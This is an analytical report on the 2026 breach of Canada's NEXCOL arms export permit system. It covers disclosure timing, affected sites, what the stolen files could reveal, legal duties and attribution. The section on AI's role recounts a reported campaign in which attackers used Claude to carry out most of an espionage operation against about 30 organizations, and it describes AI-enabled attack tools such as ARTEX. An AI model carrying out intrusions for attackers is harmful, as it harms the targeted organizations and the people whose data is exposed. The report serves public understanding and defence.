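A department may have different deadlines for reporting an incident within the government, notifying the people affected and telling the public. Global Affairs Canada could have alerted the Cyber Centre within an hour and still announced the breach five days later. Anand said the department and the Cyber Centre were working together but did not say when they started.

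There can be good reasons to delay announcing a breach, since an early announcement can warn intruders that investigators have found them or draw other attackers to an unfixed flaw. These reasons became weaker for NEXCOL on 28 November, when the department put the repaired site back online. They may still have applied to other federal systems, because the office warned on Monday that more patching might be necessary.

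Earlier breaches give a rough comparison for the time to disclosure. The government disclosed the 2022 intrusion at Global Affairs Canada five days after detecting it, and the 2024 one six days after the department cut off remote access. It disclosed the 2025 breach at the contractor 2Keys on 9 September, 23 days after receiving an alert on 17 August, according to *Data breach in the Canadian government exposes phone numbers and email accounts*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security institute. That breach affected more than 880,000 phone numbers and 85,000 email addresses.

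By those precedents, five days was normal for Global Affairs Canada and quick for the federal government. The comparison is less favourable if the count starts with the first unauthorized activity on federal networks, because the government had been detecting such activity for several weeks before it told the public.

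## Other federal systems and what officials disclosed after 1 December

The government has reported a loss of data from only one federal system, NEXCOL. Officials also closed the Canadian Armed Forces recruitment portal and a second Department of National Defence web page after noticing suspicious activity, and took other public websites offline to install security patches. On 3 December the Cyber Centre said that intruders had compromised no information apart from the export control data.

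### Which systems were involved

The table sorts the systems by what officials and news reports had disclosed about them by 5 December.

| Group | System | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data taken | NEXCOL, Global Affairs Canada | Intruders broke in; the department became aware on 25 November | Back online on 28 November |
| Suspicious activity, no reported loss | Canadian Armed Forces recruitment portal | Officials closed it as a precaution | Offline on 1 December; reopening date unclear |
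| Suspicious activity, no reported loss | Another National Defence web page, name not given | The department took it down on 25 November | Unclear |
| Precaution only | Other public websites, names not given | Staff took them offline to apply patches | Officials described the closures as temporary |

All the closures in the last three rows were precautions. The two National Defence sites are in a separate group because staff had noticed something suspicious before closing them. Officials reported nothing similar for the other sites.

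Officials were slow to give details. MobileSyrup's *Feds may take down some sites due to AI-powered cyberattack* (2026) reported on 1 December that they would not confirm what the attack had affected. Defence Minister David McGuinty mentioned closed sites that day, but news reports named only the recruitment site.

Similar closures in October were a response to newly discovered software flaws, whereas in November the government had detected unauthorized activity on its own networks. *Some government websites still down in response to security risk* (Morrison, 2026) reports that governments and companies worked overnight to fix the October flaws, which were in PHP, a programming language vital to about 70 percent of the world's websites. Researchers had found them with the help of AI. An attacker could have used the flaws against a site that staff had not yet fixed, but officials have not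 publicly connected them to NEXCOL.

Brent Arnold, a cybersecurity and privacy lawyer, told CBC News that an attack on the Canada Revenue Agency or the immigration authorities could expose social insurance numbers and passport details. He was describing a possible future attack, and officials have not reported a loss from either in this breach.

Trinh called NEXCOL the "primary target", which suggests that the attackers set out to get export files, but they could also have tried many federal sites and succeeded at this one. The known pattern of one breach, two sites with suspicious activity and a wider round of patching fits both explanations.

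### The recruitment portal

People who wanted to join the Canadian Armed Forces could not start an application online while the portal was closed. *Federal cyberattack disrupts military hiring, exposes export files* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a notice on the site promised to restore services "as quickly as possible". The closure came during a recruitment drive that followed years of staff shortages.

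It is unclear when the portal closed or reopened. It was offline by midday on 1 December, when the Associated Press reported McGuinty's remarks about it. A French-language report the next day described it as "temporarily closed", which could mean that it was working again or that officials expected it to reopen soon.

The number of applicants who gave up because of the outage is also unknown, and the military may have trouble working it out. Auditor General Karen Hogan had previously found that the military did not properly track why 12 out of 13 recruits dropped out during recruitment, according to the business news site The Logic. Someone who found the portal closed and never came back might not appear in the recruitment figures.

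Wilson wrote that the breach had "also reached" National Defence and that McGuinty had confirmed an attack on the recruitment site. The Cyber Centre later gave a milder account, saying that officials had taken the site offline because of suspicious online activity and that no data was lost. Staff might reasonably call it an attack even if someone only probed the site or tried stolen passwords without getting in. In its published remarks, the Cyber Centre did not make clear whether anyone got in.

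The department told CBC News that it had taken down the other web page on 25 November, the day Global Affairs Canada became aware of the NEXCOL breach. Both departments could have acted on a shared warning, or one could have alerted the other. The date alone does not show that the same intruder was responsible.

### McGuinty's remarks of 2 December

McGuinty told reporters at a cybersecurity conference on 2 December that the attack was under control but that he had no new details about who was behind it or how much damage they had done, according to CP24's *'We are not doomed'* (2026), a Canadian Press story. Patching was still under way.

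McGuinty's two statements are consistent, because an attack can be under control before anyone knows its full extent. Staff can close the route an intruder used, cancel stolen passwords and cut off access within hours, but they may need weeks to find out which files the intruder opened. The first statement is still hard to assess without knowing how the intruders got in.

McGuinty also said that "aucun document important", or no important document, had been lost, according to a French-language report, *Il est difficile d'attribuer un mobile à la cyberattaque du fédéral* (Bronskill, 2026). Readers could easily misunderstand this remark because the subheading gives it on its own, as if it applied to the whole attack. In the article, it completes a sentence about the temporary closure of the recruitment portal.

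McGuinty's remark almost certainly concerned only the portal. He had confirmed the day before that intruders had stolen government data, and Anand had said that 125,000 documents were affected. If McGuinty had meant the whole attack, he would have been dismissing all of those files as unimportant, and the Cyber Centre called the same breach "serious" a day later. Bronskill does not say whether McGuinty spoke in English or French, so it is uncertain exactly what he meant by "important". The word allows for the possibility that minor documents were lost, which the Cyber Centre's statement about the portal rules out.

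Scott Jones, chief of the Communications Security Establishment, also spoke at a cybersecurity conference that day. He said AI was making attacks easier but was also helping defenders, and that software was becoming more secure. He said people would have to get used to digital disruptions, which he compared to a traffic jam caused by a highway accident. The comparison works well for the recruitment portal, where the harm largely ends once the site reopens, but less well for NEXCOL, because restoring the website did not recover the data.

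### The Cyber Centre's statement of 3 December

The Cyber Centre gave the clearest official answer about other systems in a media statement on Thursday, 3 December. It said no information had been compromised in any incident other than the "serious breach" of export control data, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026), another Canadian Press story. It added that the incidents showed the persistence of cyber threats and the importance of strong defences.

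The Canadian Press quoted only parts of the statement and paraphrased the main finding. The original may have included a qualification such as "at this time" or "based on the investigation so far", which would make the finding considerably weaker. The headline's wording, "no new breaches", also differs slightly from the article's. The finding does not rule out other break-ins in which intruders took nothing.

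The finding would also be true if the damage at Global Affairs Canada were greater than Anand had said, because any additional NEXCOL files would still be export control data. Her figures were provisional, and Trinh was still giving the same ones on 5 December.

### How much the finding can show

Investigators usually look for signs of data theft in records of who signed in, which files they opened and how much data left the network. A large overnight transfer to an unfamiliar address is fairly easy to spot, but an intruder who signs in with an employee's password and reads a few files a day can look much like the employee. Some systems keep few records or delete them after a short time, and a skilled intruder may erase the rest.

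A finding of no loss is therefore most reliable for a single system that investigators have examined closely. The recruitment portal was a known problem with its own records to check, so the Cyber Centre could reasonably reach a specific conclusion about it. Showing that intruders took nothing from any other federal system is much harder, because investigators must first know which systems exist and then get usable records from them.

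Hogan's 2025 audit gives some reason for caution on both points. The auditors found that Shared Services Canada's device inventory, which it had been working on since 2017, was incomplete. During one attack, the Communications Security Establishment could not get key information for a week, a delay that the auditors traced to Shared Services. A similar delay this time would have taken up most of the eight days between the discovery of the NEXCOL breach and the Cyber Centre's statement. The government may have fixed these problems since the audit, and the Cyber Centre's own sensors would have given it some information without help from other agencies.

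The government worded its statement more carefully after the 2025 breach at its contractor 2Keys. It said that "at this time" there was "no indication" that anyone had disclosed sensitive data beyond phone numbers and email addresses, according to Canadian Government Executive's *Government of Canada Chief Information Officer issues statement on data security incident*. That wording didn't rule out later evidence. The Cyber Centre's finding, at least as The Canadian Press paraphrased it, is more categorical even though it covers many more systems.

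The finding also applies only to federal networks, so it does not show whether other organizations with similar incidents lost data.

The finding is still useful evidence about federal systems, because the Cyber Centre had access to classified intelligence and network data that outsiders lack, and had a strong reason not to give a public assurance it might soon have to withdraw. It is reasonable to treat NEXCOL as the only known loss, though another may yet be discovered.

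### Parliament and NATO

Jones was at the House of Commons defence committee on 26 November, the day after Global Affairs Canada learned of the breach. The government did not announce it for another four days, so MPs who relied on public information could not have known to ask him about NEXCOL. Later questions from the committee would be more useful if they addressed gaps in the official account, especially the date of entry and the basis for the Cyber Centre's finding.

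Anand was in Brussels on 1 December for a meeting of NATO foreign ministers. She released her figures that evening, Ottawa time, when it was after midnight in Brussels. She planned to raise both cyber and hybrid threats at Wednesday's meeting. Hybrid threats are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation.

On Tuesday Anand had met NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte. They discussed Canada's new national security strategy, the Arctic and support for Ukraine, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Anand meets with NATO Secretary General* (2026). She also told him that Canada expected its defence spending to reach 4 percent of gross domestic product this decade. The department did not mention the breach in its account of the meeting.

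Rutte had put what he called Russia's campaign of hostile actions on the ministers' agenda, according to NATO (2026). Anand could naturally have raised cyberattacks under that item, though the agenda is not evidence that Russia broke into NEXCOL. NATO's summary of the 2 December meeting lists Euro-Atlantic security, deterrence and defence, and support for Ukraine. These subjects are broad enough to include cyberattacks, so the summary does not show whether Anand raised the issue or how her allies responded.

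### Carney on AI safety and offensive capabilities

Prime Minister Mark Carney concentrated on international rules for AI. He said on 2 December that the next six months would be "essential" to how well the leading AI countries could agree on safety measures. He said Canada would work through the G7, the G20 and smaller coalitions, and could offer its AI expertise and its experience in building international organizations. Even if other countries accept his proposed technology stability board, it would do little about attack tools that people have already copied, such as ARTEX.

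Carney took a harder line on 3 December. He told reporters that cyber threats had changed "quite dramatically" in six months, citing the speed of AI and recent warnings about quantum computing. He said Canada had strong defences but also offensive capabilities, which it would use "if appropriate".

Offensive capabilities are ways to break into, disrupt or shut down an opponent's systems. Canada has used them before, for example against the infrastructure behind the 2025 phishing campaign. In the published remarks, Carney did not name a target or say that Canada had acted against the NEXCOL intruders.

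The government would also need to know whom to act against. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so disabling the server that contacted NEXCOL could harm a bystander and leave the intruder free to use another. The day before Carney spoke, McGuinty said he had nothing new to report about who was responsible.

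## What the permit files can reveal and who is affected

The harm from the breach depends mainly on which documents the intruders took, and officials have said very little about that. The application rules give more detail, but only about what a NEXCOL file normally contains.

### What officials have said about the documents

Anand's statement, as published by the Palliser Post, gave a total and described the documents only as "from the system". BNN Bloomberg reported that the Cyber Centre referred to export control data. Quintet writes that Anand said the files contained military and commercial information, but that description is not in the sentences he quotes from her, and it would fit almost any export application. Nichols reported that BetaKit had asked Anand's office on 1 December what the breach affected. The published parts of Anand's update that evening do not break the documents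 down by type.

Almost 3,500 of the 2025 applications were for goods on the munitions list, which covers far more than ammunition. InternetUA's *Виток військових даних. Хакери зламали одну з систем уряду Канади* (2026), a Ukrainian news item that credits Washenko's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system* (2026), changed the description further in translation, reporting that these applications concerned ammunition. Some of the affected documents may be unrelated to exports, because NEXCOL also handles arms import permits and related certificates, as ThreatRoundup notes.

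None of these reports says that NEXCOL held classified material, and Quintet wrote on 2 December that the government had not said whether any of the files were classified. Canadian officials classify information if its release could injure the national interest. They mark it "protected" if its release could instead injure a person, a company or another interest outside the national interest. Federal security rules normally keep classified documents off websites that the public can reach, so most of the NEXCOL files probably had no marking higher than "protected". An exporter could still have attached a classified document by mistake, and a large collection of unclassified files can reveal things that no single file does.

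### How much 125,000 documents could be

If each document names only one party, the 125,000 documents average about 27 for each of the 4,600 parties. A document can name several parties, however, and if each named three, the average party would appear in about 82. The distribution is probably very uneven, since a large manufacturer may have hundreds of documents in the system and a foreign buyer only one.

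Estimating how many applications the documents represent requires guessing how many documents each application carried, and the estimate changes greatly with that guess. If each carried five, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would equal 25,000 applications, or more than four years of filings at the 2025 rate of 5,724 a year.

| Assumed documents per application | Equivalent applications | Years of filings at the 2025 rate |
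|---|---|---|
| 2 (the required minimum) | 62,500 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 12,500 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 6,250 | 1.1 |

The first row covers a longer period than NEXCOL has probably existed, although the department could have moved older files across from EXCOL.

Even a correct guess would not show how old the files are, because the calculation assumes that the intruders reached every application from consecutive recent years. They could instead have reached a tenth of the files from a much longer period, or only those of certain exporters. The department could settle the question by publishing the range of dates on the files.

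### What someone could do with the files

A drawing of Prairie Strut's actuator could give a rival the dimensions, materials and tolerances, saving months of measuring a purchased sample. A foreign intelligence service would be more interested in performance, such as the load at which a part fails or the range of a sensor, because an opposing force could exploit those limits. The service could also search the files for Canadian parts that its country's industry cannot make, then try to buy them through a front company. A criminal could sell a drawing or threaten to publish it, but could do little else with it.

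The exporter must give officials enough detail to find the right entry on the control list, which is usually much less than a factory needs to make the part. One data sheet can be enough, and some data sheets contain little more detail than a sales brochure. A rival who obtained the file would also lack the manufacturing process, the test records and the customer's approval. But the technical information stays useful for a long time, because armed forces keep aircraft and vehicles for decades.

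Price information loses its value sooner. Exporters do not have to attach contracts or invoices, but they must state the quantity and value of each item, so anyone with the application can work out a unit price. Suppose Prairie Strut declared $1.2 million for its twenty actuators, or $60,000 each. Because applicants may assume an exchange rate up to 15 percent above the real one, the true price could be as low as about $52,000, and a rival that offered $57,000 for the next order could still lose. An attached contract would show the actual price and might also include delivery dates and payment terms.

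A Canadian company that knowingly acquired a stolen trade secret could be committing an offence under the Criminal Code. That should deter most established Canadian competitors, but it would have less effect on a foreign state-owned company.

An intelligence service could learn more from the quantities. Repeated orders for one spare part give an idea of how many aircraft a country keeps flying, and a sudden large order might mean it expects to fly them more. The published totals by country cannot show this. But a permit sets only a maximum, so an application alone does not show how much the exporter shipped.

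End-use certificates identify the buyer and the military that will use the goods. A rival company could use them as a customer list, and an intelligence service might learn of a purchase the buyer's government had not announced. Arms traffickers could copy the letterhead, wording and signature to forge a certificate and persuade another country to release weapons to a false buyer. The forgery would be harder to use in Canada, where permit officers can ask an embassy to check it and a private buyer's statement must be no more than six months old.

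Names, job titles and email addresses are the least secret part of most files, and many are already on company websites. They become more dangerous when combined with details of a real sale. A criminal could write to the Chilean repair firm about its twenty actuators and ask it to pay the invoice into a new bank account. An intelligence service could use the same details to plant malicious software at a supplier or approach an engineer. The repair firm could catch the payment fraud by phoning Prairie Strut on a number it already had, but an approach to an engineer is harder to detect.

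The ordinary application does not require social insurance numbers or passports, so mass identity theft is less likely than it would be after a breach at the tax agency. Individuals who applied to export firearms may be at risk of burglary, because their applications would include a description of the weapon and an address, in many cases presumably a home address.

### What defence companies told CTV News

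Al Vigier, chief executive of Caseway, an AI automation company with government and military contracts, called the information in NEXCOL "extremely sensitive" in an interview with Trinh for CTV News. He said that for a defence company it was "essentially your entire product line and customer list all in one place". That may be nearly true for a company that sells mainly to militaries overseas, but it is less accurate for one whose customers are mostly in Canada or the United States, because most of those sales need no export permit.

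Vigier told affected companies to expect "targeted phishing campaigns" that used AI. He said an attacker could quote the real application number, customer and product, and that the recipient would very likely open the email. Exporters therefore cannot treat a correct application number as proof that a message came from the government. Global Affairs Canada's genuine notices about the breach could also look much like the phishing that Vigier described.

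Trinh also interviewed the head of a robotics company, whom CTV News did not name so that he could speak freely. He worried that the files together could give a sophisticated intelligence service "a fairly detailed picture of Canada's emerging defence industrial capabilities", including some that companies had not disclosed. Start-ups, which also use NEXCOL, may be especially exposed because, while a large manufacturer's main products are usually well known, a start-up's first application might describe a product it has not announced.

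The robotics executive said companies had invested heavily in their supply chains and commercial relationships, and that the disclosure could undermine years of work. He feared that continued attacks would stall Canada's plans for a sovereign defence industry. Trinh reports that the Defence Investment Agency awarded more than $10.5 billion in contracts in the past year, for work including fighter jets, Arctic radar and drone defence. These contracts give an idea of what Canada is trying to build. They don't indicate what the intruders took, because a company does not need an export permit to sell to its own government.

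He also pointed out that more than half of Canada's defence exports go to the United States, and said the intruders might have obtained information about American clients. Most of those exports are exempt from permits, so American companies that supply parts to Canadian exporters may be more exposed than American buyers.

The robotics executive blamed Russia and called the breach part of "a cyber war". He complained that the federal government did not seem to understand how AI had changed the rules of engagement.

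Vigier and the robotics executive described possible harm rather than a known misuse of the files. Early coverage quoted individual executives instead of industry associations, so it is hard to tell how many exporters shared their fears. Outside commentators said more about the government's silence than about the documents. Quintet argued that the government owed businesses a clear account of what the intruders took and when officials learned of the loss.

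### Who received a notice

Global Affairs Canada said Anand ordered the notices on Monday, 30 November. The next evening, she said the department had contacted all the affected people and organizations, according to Caruso-Moro and Niari. If officials started that Monday, they contacted about 4,600 parties in roughly a day, which is feasible by email but would be difficult by telephone.

"All" could only mean the parties that officials had identified by then. Anand's wording had also changed, from "users" to "individuals or organizations". A user would ordinarily be someone who had filed an application or opened an account. The broader phrase could include a foreign buyer who had signed an end-use statement but never visited the website. She did not say whether the department had written to such people.

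Trinh reported on 5 December that the department said it had notified everyone affected, but that Caseway had received nothing. Both accounts could be true if the breach did not affect Caseway's files, and it is unclear whether the company had any in NEXCOL. Notices to other exporters could have gone to old email addresses or to consultants who had filed the applications for them.

By 2 December the government had not said how much it would tell each business about its own files, according to Quintet. A general warning would do little more than alert a company to the breach. With a list of application numbers and attachments, Prairie Strut could see that the breach affected its Chilean sale, warn the repair firm and check what it had submitted about the American valve. The company should have its own copies, since permit holders must keep records, but it cannot tell from them which documents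 an intruder opened.

### The rules on personal information

The Privacy Act governs how federal institutions handle personal information, but the detailed rules on reporting breaches come from Treasury Board policy. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Privacy Practices, a privacy breach is "material" if it carries a real risk of significant harm to an individual, such as financial loss, identity theft, damage to reputation or physical injury. An institution must report a material breach to the Privacy Commissioner and the Treasury Board Secretariat within seven days of deciding that it is material. It must also notify the people affected.

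The seven days run from that decision, not from the intrusion. If Global Affairs Canada made the decision on 25 November, it had until 2 December to report. Anand said in a statement on 30 November that privacy specialists were helping the department, but not whether it had told the Commissioner. Officials could reasonably reach different conclusions about different files. A purchasing manager's office number would probably not meet the test by itself, while a firearm owner's home address might.

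The Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament rather than to the government, investigates complaints about federal institutions. The Commissioner can make findings and recommendations under the Privacy Act but cannot order a department to follow them. *Canada Border Services Agency's Unauthorized Disclosure of Employee Personal Information* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) describes one such investigation. In February 2025 the office received complaints that the border agency had disclosed personal information about more than 18,000 employees to colleagues who had no authority to see it. The agency's investigation found four earlier breaches with similar causes. The Commissioner's office published its findings on 26 February 2026 and concluded that the agency had responded appropriately and reduced the chance of another breach.

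That was an internal leak, whereas an investigation of NEXCOL would also have to examine how the department defended itself against outsiders. If it began in December 2026 and moved at the same pace, it would end around December 2027. The Commissioner has also sought more reporting of breaches, telling parliamentarians on 2 February 2026 that he had made recommendations on "notification to my office in cases of breaches" (openparliament.ca, 2026).

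### Why company secrets are treated differently

The Privacy Act defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. The name and email address of Prairie Strut's export manager would qualify, but the company's drawings and prices generally would not. If intruders took all of these, the privacy rules might require the department to notify the manager about the contact details without requiring it to tell the company about the drawings.

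A second federal law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, does not fill this gap, because it covers personal information that businesses handle. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada oversees both laws and reports on them to Parliament every year, most recently in *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026).

Companies get more protection from the Access to Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It generally bars departments from releasing a company's trade secrets or confidential technical and commercial information. A department that is considering releasing such records must normally notify the company and let it object. These rules apply when officials choose to release records, and they include no similar procedure for theft.

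The government promised to notify organizations as well as individuals after the NEXCOL breach, so companies did not have to rely on privacy law to hear about it. Compensation would be harder to get. A company could try to sue the government for negligence, but it would have to show that the department failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a loss. If Prairie Strut lost its next bid, it would have trouble proving that the winner had seen the stolen prices rather than offered a better price on its own.

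### Whether exporters must warn foreign partners

Even though the breach happened on a government system, Prairie Strut's contract with the Chilean firm might require it to report any loss of the buyer's confidential information. The contract's wording would determine whether that includes a copy held by the government.

The American valve adds a further complication, because the ITAR generally forbids foreign companies to pass American military technical data to anyone the State Department has not approved. The department strongly encourages companies to report their own suspected violations but usually does not require them to. However, anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of a transfer of controlled data to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, must inform the department immediately.

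It is unclear whether that duty covers a theft from a Canadian government website. Prairie Strut gave the papers to its own government because the permit process required them, and officials have not identified the intruders or any country they were working for. The papers may also contain little technical data. A cautious exporter would still tell its American supplier, which may hold the US licence and need to decide whether to contact the State Department.

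A separate Pentagon contract clause requires contractors, and the subcontractors it covers, to report a cyber incident affecting protected defence information on their own systems within 72 hours of discovering it. NEXCOL belongs to the Canadian government, so its breach alone would probably not start that deadline for an exporter. The deadline could apply later if an attacker used the stolen files to break into the exporter's own network.

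## Who did it and what part AI played

In a statement that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published on 30 November, the Office of the Chief Information Officer said that unauthorized activity on federal networks "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools". By 5 December the government had not identified the intruders or released any evidence that attackers had used AI.

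### What the government claimed about AI

In that sentence, the office claimed only that attackers used AI tools somewhere on federal networks, and it qualified the claim with "appears". It did not claim that they used the tools to break into NEXCOL, or that they needed them to get in.

Attackers probably used AI tools on federal networks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security runs sensors on federal systems and had been tracking servers that run such tools, so it was well placed to recognize them. The office also placed the activity "within" the government's networks, whereas the September reports concerned outside requests to public websites, which the centre called routine. Finding the tools running inside a network would be more serious, but the office did not say whether staff had done so or had found intruders and inferred the use of AI from their behaviour.

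The case that AI was used in the NEXCOL breach itself depends largely on one sentence from Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand, which Bot Mutiny quoted from Associated Press' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Anand said that officials uncovered the breach "following the detection of unauthorized activity within Government of Canada networks". She then said that this activity appeared to involve AI-enabled tools, so her statement about AI describes the wider activity and not the breach.

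"Following" gives only the order of events, so officials may have tracked one intruder to NEXCOL or come across a second, unrelated one.

Some journalists dropped this distinction. According to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026), Anand said that hackers apparently used AI tools to breach the permit system. BNN Bloomberg more cautiously called the apparent attack on NEXCOL part of "a broader pattern". Anand would have had little reason to mention the wider activity if her officials thought it irrelevant, so AI probably played some part at NEXCOL, though officials have not said what.

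There is even less evidence that the intruders needed AI. The Office of the Chief Information Officer described many of the techniques and weaknesses as well known, which suggests that AI usually speeds up attacks that were already possible. But Reuters' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly use AI models to find obscure weaknesses in widely used software. If the NEXCOL intruders exploited such a weakness, AI may have made the breach possible.

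Officials have not said when any patch for the flaw was released or when the department planned to install it. Those dates would help to settle how much AI mattered. Suppose a patch came out on a Monday and the department planned to install it that Friday. An attacker who needed a week to exploit the flaw by hand would have been too late, while one who used AI to do it in a day would have got in. If the patch had been available for six months, any competent attacker would have had time, and AI would have made little difference.

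### How investigators infer the use of AI

Investigators often start with speed, which can show that requests were automated but doesn't by itself show that AI was involved. If a website's logs showed 3,000 requests from one visitor in ten minutes, or five a second, no person could have typed them. Simple scripts have worked at that pace for decades, and search engines and ordinary security scanners also send requests in bulk.

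A better sign is how an attacker reacts to something unexpected. A simple script that gets an unfamiliar error message will usually stop or repeat itself, whereas an AI agent may try a different approach within seconds. This sign can mislead too, because a good programmer can prepare for many errors and a team of people can react quickly.

Investigators may also recognize a known tool from its traffic or from the software on the server behind an attack. That shows what the attacker had available, but not how much of the work the AI did. A person may have found the way in and used the tool only for routine searching. Recognizing the tool also does little to identify the attacker when thousands of people have copied it, as they have with ARTEX, the AI-enabled attack framework that the Cyber Centre described in November.

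The company that runs an AI model may have the best evidence, since its records can include the attacker's instructions and the model's replies. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported an espionage campaign it had found on its own service. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organizations, had broken into a few of them, and had left 80 to 90 percent of the work to the model. Claude had sometimes invented login details that did not work.

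An AI provider's records cover the attacker's conversation with the model but not the victim's network, so investigators still have to match them to the victim's logs. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no records with a provider. Investigators who found none for NEXCOL therefore could not conclude that the intruders had worked without AI.

### What the Cyber Centre published about ARTEX

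In a November advisory, ten days before the government announced the breach, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security released more detail about a different set of attacks. It reported that servers running ARTEX were targeting Canadian organizations. The table compares that report with the government's statements about federal networks and NEXCOL.

| Question | ARTEX activity against Canadian organizations | Federal networks and NEXCOL |
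|---|---|---|
| Which AI tool did the attackers use? | ARTEX | Not disclosed |
| What is the sign of AI? | The activity came from servers running the tool | Not disclosed |
| How long did it last? | Several months, and still continuing | Detected over several weeks on federal networks; no dates of entry for NEXCOL |
| Did the attackers get in? | The Cyber Centre warned that targeting alone did not show this | Yes, at NEXCOL |
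| Who was responsible? | Not attributed | Not attributed |

Outsiders still had to trust the Cyber Centre's identification of the ARTEX servers, but they knew which tool it had found and could look for it on their own networks. In the statement about federal networks, "AI-enabled tools" could mean ARTEX, another product or an ordinary chatbot, so outsiders don't know what to look for.

Microsoft had published even more about Storm-0940, a group it described as Chinese, naming the tool and giving the approximate number of targets. The Cyber Centre cited Microsoft's report but said that other publicly reported ARTEX activity remained unattributed, so even clear evidence of ARTEX at NEXCOL would not show that Storm-0940 was responsible.

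Timing partly explains the contrast. The Cyber Centre's advisory followed months of ARTEX activity, while Global Affairs Canada had known about the NEXCOL breach for only five days when Anand announced it. Officials may also be withholding evidence to keep the intruders from learning how the Cyber Centre detects them.

On the other hand, ministers have reasons to emphasize AI. An attack by AI can seem harder to prevent than one that exploits an unpatched flaw, and Prime Minister Mark Carney was already asking other countries to agree on AI safety measures. The claim may still be true, but these motives are a good reason to ask for the evidence.

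### Who could have done it

Defence Minister David McGuinty said on 2 December that he was "not in a position to offer any insight" into where the attacks came from or why, according to Trinh. He said that attacks can come from criminals, states or hackers. Bronskill took him to be suggesting that any of the three could be behind this breach. By "hackers" McGuinty presumably meant people who hack for a political cause or for attention, since criminals and spies hack too.

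McGuinty added that the Communications Security Establishment might be unable to name the culprit publicly because of "limitations in terms of what they can say". The agency could therefore know who broke in but keep it secret, for example to protect an informant or a surveillance method. The next day, a reporter asked Carney whether the government would reveal who was responsible. Carney said it was possible to "narrow the field of state and non-state actors", but he did not promise to name anyone.

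News coverage up to 5 December mentions no claim of responsibility, ransom demand or offer to sell the files. No named security expert in that coverage argued for or against the involvement of a state actor. The robotics executive who spoke to Trinh anonymously accused Russia and thought Canada's support for Ukraine could have made it a target, but he offered no technical evidence.

Canada's intelligence assessments make Russia a plausible suspect, though not the most obvious one. According to the national cyber threat assessment for 2025–2026, as reported in Burnaby Now's *State adversaries getting bolder in cyberspace, Canadian threat forecast warns*, Canada is very likely a valuable espionage target for Russia because of its NATO membership, support for Ukraine and presence in the Arctic. Indian state-sponsored actors were also likely spying on federal networks, according to the same assessment.

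The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) called China the most sophisticated and active state cyber threat to Canada. In November 2026 it repeated that Chinese actors "almost certainly" posed the greatest ongoing threat of cyberespionage. Both judgments are about who usually attacks Canada, and the Cyber Centre made them before Global Affairs Canada found the breach.

A skilled break-in is weaker evidence of a government attacker than it used to be, because AI now helps less skilled attackers too, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in June.

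Another way to compare the suspects is to ask what each would probably do with the files.

| Possible culprit | What one would expect | Public evidence by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Searches for particular weapons, buyers or countries; no public claim; later approaches to exporters and their suppliers | No claim reported; officials have not said what the intruders searched for |
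| Criminals | A ransom demand, an offer to sell the files, or fraud based on real sales | None reported, but a victim may keep a demand private and fraud can take months |
| Activists or attention-seekers | A public claim or a leak, probably within days or weeks | None reported |

The lack of any claim of responsibility, ransom note or leak counts most against activists, who gain little from a theft unless people know they did it. It counts less against criminals and fits an intelligence service well. But only ten days had passed since the discovery, and a ransom note or leak could still appear.

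The type of data is a better reason to suspect a state. A foreign military could learn from drawings, quantities and end-use certificates for years, while a criminal would find them harder to turn into money than bank details. This reasoning is weaker if the intruders did not choose NEXCOL for its contents, and they may not have. The Cyber Centre said that AI-enabled tools could help attackers pick targets "based on what is exposed and vulnerable". An attacker who searched thousands of websites could have found a weakness in NEXCOL first and discovered the arms files afterwards.

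NEXCOL's logs might show which of these happened. An intruder who searched for one missile part or for sales to Ukraine probably knew what the system held. One who copied files in numerical order may have been taking whatever was there, although a spy with little time might do the same.

The categories can also overlap. The threat assessment described flourishing online markets for stolen data and ready-made attack tools, so a criminal could have taken the files and sold them to a government. A foreign intelligence service is the most plausible single suspect on the public evidence, but mainly because of what the files contain. Officials have published nothing that points to a particular country.

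### Similar incidents in other countries

The Office of the Chief Information Officer said that other organizations "within Canada and around the world" had detected similar incidents, but it did not explain what the incidents had in common. They could share an attacker, a tool or a software flaw, or only the use of AI. If the same people were responsible, evidence from another country could help to identify them. The office linked to the Cyber Centre's advisory, so the Canadian incidents may include the ARTEX activity, though the office did not say so.

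Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and most working-age benefits, took online services down after an incident on 26 November, the day after Global Affairs Canada learned of the NEXCOL breach. By 28 November the department had confirmed that the incident was a deliberate attack, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

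British officials gave at least a general reason for suspecting AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Later in that answer, he said the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled the attack. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" this.

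Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human attackers or carried out the attack itself. Martin also reported that the government had not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. The department said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost in the British attack, whereas Canadian officials have confirmed a serious breach of export control data in the attack on NEXCOL.

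The European Commission also reported an AI-assisted attack, which it first detected on 22 October. It temporarily shut down several applications and had restored most of them by 19 November. ABC News noted that Canada's statement of 30 November did not link the activity to either the European or the British attack.

The American incidents are harder to compare. The Irish Times refers to breaches of key government services in the United States as well as Britain. The Record, the news site that published Martin's article, reported on 23 November that the FBI was facing a second data breach involving its National Crime Information Center, a police database. Both are press reports, not official American accounts.

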